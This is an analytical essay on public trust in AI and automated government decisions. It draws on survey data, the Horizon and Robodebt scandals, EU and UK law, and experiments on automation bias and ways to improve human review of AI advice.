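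In most of the world, more people also use AI than trust it. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66 per cent of people in 47 countries regularly used AI on purpose, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. In advanced economies 39 per cent were willing, compared with 57 per cent in emerging ones. The University of Melbourne ran the study with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), more than 48,000 people took part between November 2024 and January 2025, so the results are nearly two years old.

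The New Times' summary of the same study, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, adds that 66 per cent relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. If that is right, many people who would not say they trust AI still don't check its output. Like the hurried official, they may be short of time.

In October 2026, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) presented a survey of nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, compared with 24 per cent in 2025. Only 12 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The 2025 survey covered six countries, so the change of countries may explain some of the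 increase. But Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of generative AI for any purpose had already risen across the same six countries, from 18 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025.

Trust might still rise some time after use does. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes another Reuters Institute survey, in which 44 per cent of people who used chatbots for news trusted the news chatbots gave, compared with 17 per cent of everyone else. About one person in ten used chatbots for news each week, so overall trust was only 20 per cent. If half of the population used them for news, and new users were as trusting as current ones, overall trust would be about 31 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, since the people who trust chatbots most are likely to have started using them first.

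In the same survey, only 4 per cent of respondents always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. The 4 per cent is a share of all respondents, most of whom do not get news from chatbots, so it does not show that chatbot users fail to check sources.

These questions are all about chatbots, news or AI in general, while the claim concerns decisions by public bodies. The difference matters because people choose to use a chatbot, but claimants don't choose the software that processes their forms. More relevantly, Pickering and colleagues found that people in the United Kingdom and Japan were fairly open to AI for routine administration but less so for complex or discretionary decisions, and that trust in government consistently predicted acceptance.

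Trust in government can change for reasons unrelated to software. AP-NORC found that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 per cent, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 per cent. If acceptance of automated decisions follows trust in government, a claimant could become more willing to accept a refusal of benefits because his party won an election. His increased confidence would not be evidence that the benefits office's software had improved.

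The polls also show that people want more control over AI. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 74 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate it, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. Even if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 per cent would want both an AI and a human to read theirs, and only 3 per cent would want the AI alone. These answers give little sign that the public is confident enough in AI to stop caring whether anyone checks it. However, people who want a human involved might be satisfied with one who checks very little.

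### What good results do to confidence

If automated services worked well, people might come to trust the governments that use them. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, with an experiment that analysed responses from 1,198 UK residents. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, covering tax, welfare benefits and bail. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person saw. In one version, people did the work, and in another, AI did routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The remaining versions described the same benefits but added a paragraph about the risk that the government would become dependent on AI, that nobody could properly challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

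After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 3.21 when people did the work and 3.71 when AI did it with clear benefits, but the sense of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50. Reading any of the paragraphs about risks raised it much further, to between 5.36 and 5.43, and lowered trust below its level for work done by people. About two-thirds of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

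Good results can therefore raise confidence in a government that uses AI, as the first step of the claim requires. But that confidence seems fragile, because a single paragraph reversed it. It also came with more unease about control, which hardly suggests that people would stop caring about review.

The experiment cannot show whether people would contest fewer decisions, because participants received no decisions and gave their ratings right after reading about an imaginary arrangement. In a pre-test with 301 people, those who read that AI decisions were hard to challenge agreed less, by 0.90 points, that they could effectively contest unfair treatment by the state. This suggests that appeals might also fall because claimants think appealing is hopeless, even if they do not trust the software.

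Suppose appeals against the benefits office's refusals fall from 50 to 25 a year. The software may have improved, claimants may trust it more, or they may have given up. If the software had improved, a tribunal would probably overturn a smaller share of the refusals it reviewed. If the tribunal still overturns 40 per cent, people with good cases have probably become as reluctant to appeal as people with weak ones. To find out whether they trust the software or have given up, the office would have to ask claimants why they did not appeal.

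Wuttke and colleagues also describe how success could weaken review even if no one's trust increases. As a government automates more of its work, it keeps fewer staff who can do that work, which makes it harder to notice poor decisions or take the work back. They call this general pattern "failure by success". Their experiment measured how people react to hearing about this danger, not whether governments lose expertise this way. Bainbridge's account of operators who never learned to run a plant by hand gives some reason to think they could.

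### When a promise of review creates the confidence

Public confidence may also result from a promise of human oversight, even when nobody has properly checked the decisions. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI tool, DocBot, to plan treatment. One automates everything, while the other has doctors review DocBot's plans. Many patients would prefer the second. They may assume that the doctor will catch mistakes, explain the diagnosis, listen to objections and answer for the result.

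Any of these assumptions may be false. The doctor may not understand DocBot's reasoning and may have no authority to change its plan. According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces the risks.

In-Mind supposes that DocBot is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors in 80 per cent. If every diagnosis is a yes or no, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 26 patients in every 100. DocBot will be right about 18 of these and the doctor about eight. If the doctor always insists on his own view, accuracy falls to 80 per cent. If he always defers to DocBot, accuracy stays at 90 per cent and his review only increases the patients' confidence. He improves on DocBot only if he can tell which disagreements he is right about.

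Public support for human involvement has limits. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked UK residents to choose between systems for processing visas and parking permits. The systems differed in accuracy, cost, the right to appeal and how much of the work humans did. More human involvement tended to make a system more acceptable, but it did little to make up for faults such as inaccuracy. For parking permits, people preferred less human involvement when officials would have wide discretion.

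This counts against the idea that a human signature makes people overlook bad software. But the participants knew how accurate each system was, and a claimant who sees an official's name at the bottom of a letter rarely knows this. Horvath and colleagues also found that accuracy and a right of appeal made systems more acceptable, so a government can win public support in ways that would also improve its decisions.

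The legal and policy scholar Ben Green made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people cannot provide the oversight most of these policies require. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and for agencies and suppliers to avoid blame. Green recommended that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine each agency's case.

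A defender of human oversight could reply that even a poor reviewer is better than none, because she will catch an absurd refusal and give the claimant someone to talk to. This is reasonable if the office would have bought the software anyway. Green worries that the promise of a reviewer may persuade people to accept software they would otherwise have rejected. Who is right in a given case depends on what the office would have done without that promise, which is rarely observable.

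Green's argument also changes the claim about public confidence, because pressure on the office may fall even if the public does not trust the software. People who believe that an official reads every file will see no reason to demand that somebody do so.

### Dutch civil servants after a scandal

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether officials defer to software so much that their review becomes worthless. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received advice that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the advice came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

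Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report this as a lack of evidence for automation bias, but their test compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a person. They detected no extra deference to software, but this does not show that civil servants scrutinise advice well, because officials who followed both sources too readily would have produced the same result. The later experiment with Greek teachers did detect extra deference to software, though only for harsh marks.

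In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk and wrongly pursued many families for repayment. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

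Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, public anger can improve how officials review decisions, which would support the third step of the claim. The comparison is weak because the first two samples were ordinary citizens, who may differ from civil servants in other ways. The civil servants might also have been careful about what they told researchers at the time. Nobody knows how long any extra alertness lasted, and the experiments predate the chatbots that many officials can now consult.

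### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-known British failure to question a computer involved accounting software, not AI. From around 2000, post offices recorded their sales and cash on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the self-employed sub-postmaster who ran it. The Post Office also prosecuted hundreds of people for theft, fraud or false accounting, and many went to prison. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs could make Horizon show shortfalls that did not exist.

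The law made the system's records hard to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who used a computer record as evidence in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it had not.

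That presumption is sensible in ordinary cases, because courts would hear far fewer of them if prosecutors had to call an engineer to vouch for every till receipt. But it worked badly when one side controlled the computer. Sub-postmasters needed evidence of a fault to challenge Horizon, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault records. The presumption does not fully explain the convictions, since prosecutors still had to disclose evidence that might help the defence. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew.

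Sub-postmasters contested the shortfalls for years, and the magazine *Computer Weekly* published some of their stories in 2009. In 2010, after a jury convicted a sub-postmistress who had disputed Horizon's reliability, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped the case would discourage others from doing the same. Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office brought in independent forensic accountants in 2012, but it ended their work in 2015. A lawsuit by 555 claimants eventually established Horizon's faults in court.

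In the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in 2025, its chair Sir Wyn Williams found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation kept maintaining that the system's data were always accurate. Employees who knew about the errors had reason not to trust the software and were not trusting it too much themselves, but they let courts and sub-postmasters trust it.

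The sub-postmasters exposed Horizon's errors by suing when most people had never heard of the system. More than four years after the High Court ruled on its faults, a television drama about the sub-postmasters caused widespread anger in January 2024. That anger helped them get a faster remedy, and within five months Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions at once.

In 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly. A possible compromise would keep the presumption for simple devices but require anyone relying on a complex system to disclose its known faults and recent changes.

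### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not provide other evidence, the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

Suppose a student has no income for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims benefits. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. That average is correct, but it doesn't show when she earned the money. If it is treated as her income for every fortnight, she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she truthfully reported nothing, and to owe the government money.

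Before Robodebt, an official would investigate such a mismatch, for instance by asking the employer for payroll records. Under the scheme, recipients had to find old payslips and disprove the debt themselves. The department went from roughly 20,000 of these reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Its early letters did not give the telephone number of the staff who handled the debts.

The government removed the human check mainly to save money. It had budgeted to save more than a billion Australian dollars, which it could not have done if officials had kept investigating each case. Lawyers in one of the responsible departments had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts to be based on averaged income. Catherine Holmes's royal commission, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

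Many people also complained. Within months of the scheme's expansion in 2016, they were publishing their stories online, and both the Ombudsman and a Senate committee investigated in 2017. Members of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals ruled in several cases that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings, so the question did not reach a court whose decision would have bound it in all the other cases. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court. By then it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

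The third step of the claim assumes that officials review decisions more carefully when people complain. For nearly three years, Robodebt's managers faced appeals, press criticism and official inquiries but did not restore the check they had removed. Holmes also criticised the way politicians had talked about people on benefits. Public suspicion of claimants may have protected the scheme more than any confidence in its calculations did.

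### Trust, deference or saving money

The two cases suggest different reasons for the lack of proper review:

| Possible reason | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Public trust in the software | Little sign of it, as few people outside the branches knew of Horizon | Little sign of it, as criticism began within months |
| Deference by institutions | Strong: courts presumed that the computer worked, and the Post Office insisted that it did | Some: officials treated an average as proof despite legal advice |
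| Saving money or protecting the organisation | Strong: the Post Office had its reputation and its convictions to defend | Strong: the planned savings depended on removing the check |

Jurors who convicted sub-postmasters may have trusted computers, or trusted the Post Office, a familiar and respected institution. Some people who received Robodebt letters may have paid because they assumed the government had its figures right. Public trust could have contributed to these outcomes, but neither organisation needed the public's confidence to stop checking properly.

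However, people fought these cases, and their persistence led to the inquiries. If claimants trusted a faulty system so completely that nobody complained, there would probably be no lawsuit, royal commission or report. Scandals are therefore poor evidence of how public trust affects review. They show that a government can do without review while people object loudly, but they don't show whether this also happens when few people complain. An auditor could look for such cases by redoing a random sample of decisions from systems that attract very few complaints.

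### What the law requires

Legal duties matter most where there is little public pressure, because they apply whether or not anyone is suspicious. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

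If an official signs every refusal, the benefits office can argue that a person made the decision, so it was not "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

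Otherwise, the court reasoned, people's protection would have a gap, because the bank would usually be unable to explain the score and the agency could say that it had decided nothing. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it, which matters for claimants who trust the office and never think to object.

The ruling probably covers some arrangements in which an official signs whatever the software recommends, but it is unclear which ones. The case involved two separate companies rather than a single office, and the court did not set a figure for how closely the lender must follow the score for the ruling to apply. A figure would not be enough anyway, because an agreement rate does not show whether officials rejected the right recommendations. A judge would need to know which files they read and which errors they caught, and an office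 that does not measure its own checking cannot provide this information.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but changed them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new test is whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement", which makes a signature given without real review harder to defend. The Act also permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances, as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result.

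The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, reject that output and stop the system. Under a separate article, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

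The Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, and claimants' lawyers can cite this. But an official who is aware of the bias may still have only two minutes for each file. In-Mind calls the Act's approach to oversight "at best, empirically naïve", because it expects people to reduce risks when there is little evidence that they can. The duty of effectiveness in Article 14 could be read more strictly, as requiring a maker to show that overseers catch errors in practice. Regulators will have to decide whether to require that evidence or accept a manual and an override button. The Act's separate duty on AI literacy also raises the question of whether training would help.

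The benefits office does not have to meet these requirements yet. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as benefits from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late.

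Public trust does not explain this postponement. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 70 per cent of people thought AI needed regulation, and only 43 per cent thought their own country's laws were sufficient. Until December 2027, EU claimants whose files nobody opened will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and their own countries' rules about appeals.

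## Whether education and awareness produce balanced trust

If people check automated decisions too little because they misjudge the software, teaching them about it seems likely to help, but it is less clear what the teaching has to change. After a training day, a benefits official may be able to explain that the software learned from past cases and reads handwriting badly. She may report less trust in it on a questionnaire. She may find mistakes more often when told to look for them, and she may open more files to check without being told to.

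A course can improve an official's knowledge of the software, her skill at catching errors, or how often she checks, without improving the others. Suppose she opens 20 per cent of files and catches half of the errors in them, so she finds 10 per cent of all errors. A course that only taught her how the software works would leave that figure at 10 per cent. If a course taught her to catch 80 per cent of the errors in the files she opens, the figure would rise to 16 per cent. If it also led her to open half of the files, she would find 40 per cent. For her trust to be balanced, she must also avoid overturning more of the correct recommendations than before.

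### Knowing about AI and wanting to use it

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it, contrary to what many people expect. They used data from several countries and six further studies. According to ARF's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds*, they measured literacy as objective knowledge about AI and receptivity as interest in having AI do tasks.

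This was because they were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, not because they thought it more capable or more ethical, or feared it less. An official who knows little about AI may therefore be happy to let software judge a doctor's letter without believing that it is especially accurate, so telling her its error rate may not correct any mistaken belief.

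Longoni and her co-authors warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, and suggest that companies aim their marketing at people with lower AI literacy. A supplier that follows this advice has a reason not to educate its customers. A loss of appeal could help or harm claimants. For example, an official who loses interest in software that reads typed letters better than she does may make more mistakes.

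*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experimental studies, describes an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn in which 9,000 people classified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing a recommendation. People with minimal knowledge of AI tended to resist the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge relied on it about as much as they should. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's overreliance to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

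If the same pattern holds as one person learns, a short course might make a wary beginner over-reliant. But the experiment compared different people, and those who knew most about AI may have had other advantages, such as better reasoning, that a course would not provide. Romeo and Conti conclude that higher AI literacy enables appropriate reliance, but this experiment is their main evidence.

Confidence with technology may make people less likely to challenge an AI. Monash Business School reports that, among the Greek teachers who corrected an AI's harsh marks less than a colleague's, those least likely to challenge the AI were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology. A teacher can be comfortable with software without knowing how it marks an essay. Schools often choose confident teachers to introduce new tools, and a head teacher might wrongly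 assume that they need the least training.

### Judging one's own performance

An official who checks only when she feels unsure needs to know when she is likely to be wrong. *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, is about the disconnect between how well people perform and how well they judge their performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites it when discussing whether the Dunning–Kruger effect is a good comparison for how AI affects people's self-assessment. If AI improves an official's work but not her judgement of it, she will not learn from good results when to look more closely.

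*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested whether feedback about people's own thinking, or rewards for effort, would change how they use an AI assistant. Its 704 participants worked without AI, with AI alone, or with AI plus the feedback, the rewards or both. The feedback reduced offloading to the assistant but did not make people measurably better at predicting their scores on a final test of six problems. On average, people solved 0.5 to 0.9 more problems than they had predicted, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

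The researchers also tested whether people felt surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. They measured how often someone could pick out the right answer from a random pair of one right and one wrong answer by the same person, using only that person's confidence ratings. Chance would give 50 per cent. The figure was about 75 per cent for people without AI and 70 per cent for those with AI alone, again with no significant difference between the groups. The comparison had to leave out about 300 people who got every answer right or every answer wrong, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

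Feedback can apparently change how people use an assistant without improving how well they know their own abilities. This is encouraging for the benefits office because getting officials to open files may be easier than making them good judges of their own mistakes. It also means that a course could improve checking and still look ineffective if it were judged by a test of self-knowledge. The participants also underestimated themselves, so a lesson meant to cure overconfidence would have addressed the wrong problem.

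### Information can move opinion either way

Public education is meant to change opinions as well as working habits. In February 2023, researchers began an experiment with American workers on an online labour platform, and 1,502 completed it. As part of a paid job, the workers read eight expert comments and rated their tone. Some workers read seven comments favourable to AI and one that was not, while others read seven unfavourable comments and one that was not. A comparison group read about fashion.

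Four to seven days later, a different employer sent the workers a seemingly unrelated survey asking whether they would support algorithms in place of officials for decisions such as where to send police patrols, who should receive food stamps and who should get parole. Support for using algorithms to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction was 12 percentage points higher among those who had read favourable comments than among those who had read nothing about AI, and 8 points lower among those who had read unfavourable comments. Sceptics became more supportive after reading about benefits and supporters became less so after reading about risks, but views on parole barely changed.

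This is good evidence that information can change attitudes to government algorithms for at least several days, even among people who start out disagreeing with it, but it does not show that information makes trust more accurate. The comments were about AI in general, so nobody could learn from them whether a particular system worked. Both sets of comments changed opinions, and the favourable ones had the stronger effect, so a supplier's brochure might have changed attitudes as much as a critical lesson, or more. The workers may also have been unusually open to persuasion, because only 15 per cent of them were familiar with ChatGPT, which had just come out.

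In the same experiment, the researchers randomly told workers that either an algorithm or a member of staff had assigned them their task. Those who thought an algorithm had done it were less satisfied with the assignment and put less effort into the work, but their views on government algorithms did not change. Reading comments, by contrast, did change people's views on policy. An office that surveyed its staff's opinions after a training day could therefore miss a change in how they worked, or mistake a change in their opinions for a change in their work.

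### Doctors who had taken the course

A trial in Pakistan tested doctors on the sort of mistakes their training had warned them about. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors had each completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT.

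Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received six error-free recommendations. The other half received six recommendations with deliberate errors in three of them. Three other doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. If the three cases with flawed advice accounted for the whole gap, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

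Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice, even though they were free to ignore it. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot. But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have lost more than the 28 points these doctors lost on the flawed cases, or the same number.

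The gap also overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because the comparison group had correct advice on all six cases instead of no advice. Suppose doctors would have scored 75 per cent on the three flawed cases working alone, 85 per cent with correct advice and 57 per cent with wrong advice. The gap would be 28 points, but the wrong advice would have lowered scores by only 18. The other ten points would be the benefit the comparison group got from correct advice.

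To test the course, researchers could give it to a randomly chosen half of the doctors, plant errors in the advice that all the doctors receive, and measure how much right and wrong advice each group accepts. They could repeat the test six months later to see whether the effect lasts. A software company could do the same for its developers by planting faults in AI-written code, though it would have to remove them before release.

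Some courses now include practice as well as instruction. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students, who heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built application. Such an exercise at least lets a teacher observe what students do with an AI's answer, which a written test on AI's limitations would not.

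### What a general warning does

The shortest form of education is a warning that AI can be wrong, which is true of every system and does not help anyone tell which outputs are wrong. Suppose software produces 900 correct and 100 incorrect recommendations, and a warning lowers an official's acceptance of both by ten percentage points. She now rejects ten more incorrect recommendations, but also 90 more correct ones.

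Official A, who earlier accepted 880 of the right recommendations and 70 of the wrong ones, illustrates how this affects the final decisions. The table also includes a warning that lowers her acceptance rate by ten percentage points only on the 200 claims with handwritten letters, because the software makes 60 of its 100 errors on them.

| | No warning | General warning | Warning about handwriting |
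|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 880 | 790 | 866 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 70 | 60 | 64 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 20 | 110 | 34 |
| Final errors | 90 | 170 | 98 |

The general warning nearly doubles the number of final errors, but it would still be worth giving if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The warning about handwriting would be worth giving at any ratio above about 2.3. The office might accept either ratio for refusals, where accepting a wrong recommendation deprives a claimant of his income, but it could hardly accept either for grants, where rejecting a right one deprives a claimant of money he is owed.

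The warnings look better if the official sends the files she doubts to a careful colleague instead of overturning the recommendation herself. At 15 minutes a file, the general warning gives the colleague 25 hours of extra work, in which he finds ten errors, or one every two and a half hours. The office would do as well by having him check 100 of the 1,000 files at random. With the warning about handwriting, he finds six errors in five hours, or one every 50 minutes.

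Real warnings do not always lower trust evenly, and some do nothing. Romeo and Conti describe several experiments:

- Nourani and colleagues varied whether 116 people met a system's strengths or weaknesses first. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the system could do.
- Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists positive or negative information about AI before they read mammograms, and found no significant difference in their diagnoses.
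- Kupfer and colleagues told some of 93 people choosing job candidates that the AI could make errors. Those people examined its recommendations more thoroughly, while stressing their responsibility for the decision made no significant difference.

The third result is the most hopeful for education, because the warning led people to look at the evidence. When the evidence is available, someone who looks at it can accept the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones. A warning is less useful to an official who sees only a recommendation, because all she can do is trust it a little less.

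Lower trust may not change behaviour. In another experiment in the review, by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it anyway. A course could similarly make officials more sceptical of the software without making them less likely to approve its recommendations.

Rigissa Megalokonomou, a researcher on the experiment with teachers, told Monash Business School that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they also need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail and build habits of pushing back. Her team is developing a course for teachers based on this advice. The advice fits the arithmetic above, since a warning about where errors occur helps people catch more of them for each right answer lost, but the course has not yet been shown to work.

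### Knowing the subject instead of the software

Much of the ability to spot an AI's mistakes seems to come from knowing the subject. Romeo and Conti count professional experience and expertise in the field among the strongest protections against automation bias. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds with an AI's help, those who had training in wound care or made better diagnoses at the start were less likely to agree with its false recommendations. In a smaller loan experiment with 40 students, giving participants knowledge about lending helped them rely less on incorrect predictions.

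Experience only partly protects people against wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues, also in the review, gave 27 radiologists an AI's suggested ratings of mammograms. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The most experienced did much better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

A day of training on how doctors describe illness might still prevent more wrong refusals at the benefits office than a day on how machine learning works. An official who knows that "fit for light duties" does not mean fit for a claimant's old job on a building site can see that the software has misread the letter, even if she doesn't know why. But expertise takes years to build, which is another reason to let officials decide some claims without the software.

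### Changing the task

An employer can also change the work so that checking is easier to do or harder to skip. Romeo and Conti favour this approach, and argue that getting people to verify an AI's output is more promising than explaining the output to them. The 35 studies they reviewed appeared between 2015 and April 2025 and included 19,774 participants.

Explanations often helped less than expected. In the mammogram experiment, heatmaps of the areas the AI had focused on improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right but tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists looked at the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In a study of personnel selection with 1,403 people, complex explanations increased mental effort without reducing the harm from wrong advice. Very simple explanations misled the 220 psychiatrists in another study.

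Vasconcelos and colleagues found a case where explanations did help. They asked 731 people to solve mazes with an AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit. If the maze is hard and the explanation makes the AI's route easy to check, people check it and accept fewer wrong answers. This explains many of the cases where explanations fail to help. A heatmap shows a radiologist where the AI looked, but she must still decide whether there is a tumour. An official who can see the payslip line behind a figure, by contrast, can check it in seconds.

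Romeo and Conti's preference for verification is plausible, but the evidence in their review is uneven. They do not combine the results into an overall estimate, and almost half of the participants come from the single experiment on aircraft. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people who checked more made better decisions, but this may be because careful people do both. Romeo and Conti also acknowledge that their search missed several relevant studies. They left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on this subject.

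#### Making people decide first

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making 199 people think before they accepted an AI's advice on healthier ingredients. People had to ask for the advice, wait for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with simple explanations. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. Participants trusted and liked these designs less than the explanations, so a manager who chose a design by staff preference would probably choose one that leads people to accept more wrong advice.

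Other evidence on deciding before seeing the AI's answer is mixed. When Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge a defendant's guilt, those who saw an AI's assessment before forming a view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But Spillner and colleagues, as described earlier, found more over-reliance when people decided first. Cabitza and colleagues found that seeing the AI's answer first improved radiologists' and cardiologists' diagnoses overall but also made them more likely to follow its mistakes. Those who decided first sometimes clung to their own view, or became complacent after the AI had agreed with them.

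The choice therefore depends partly on how often the software is wrong. If it is nearly always right, asking the official to decide first may cause more errors through stubbornness than it prevents. Deciding first also takes as long as deciding the claim without software. The office could find time for this with refusals that involve handwritten letters, where mistakes are most common and most harmful, but not with every file.

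#### Stating how uncertain the advice is

A second trial with AI-trained doctors added information to the advice itself. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to Veeva, ChatGPT generated the recommendations in advance and every doctor saw the same ones, so that prompting skill would not affect the result.

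The control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and saw a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors with this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. All the doctors had taken AI training, so the extra information on the screen provided a benefit that the training had not.

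The trial does not show how much of the effect came from the general accuracy figure and how much from the lights. The arithmetic of warnings suggests that the lights had most of the effect, because only they distinguish one case from another. But the lights are reliable only if the models behind them detect the errors. The researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, and other models may detect such errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all three models misread the same handwriting that the benefits software misread, the official would see a green light beside a wrong refusal and have even less reason to open the file.

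#### Time, rewards and feedback

Cao and colleagues varied how long 40 people had to study a problem before seeing an AI's suggestion, and how long they had afterwards to decide. People stayed closer to the suggestion when they had less time to decide, and trusted their own judgement more when they had more time to study the problem first. The effects were weaker for puzzles that required more reasoning. Training officials in critical thinking may therefore help little if they have only two minutes for each file.

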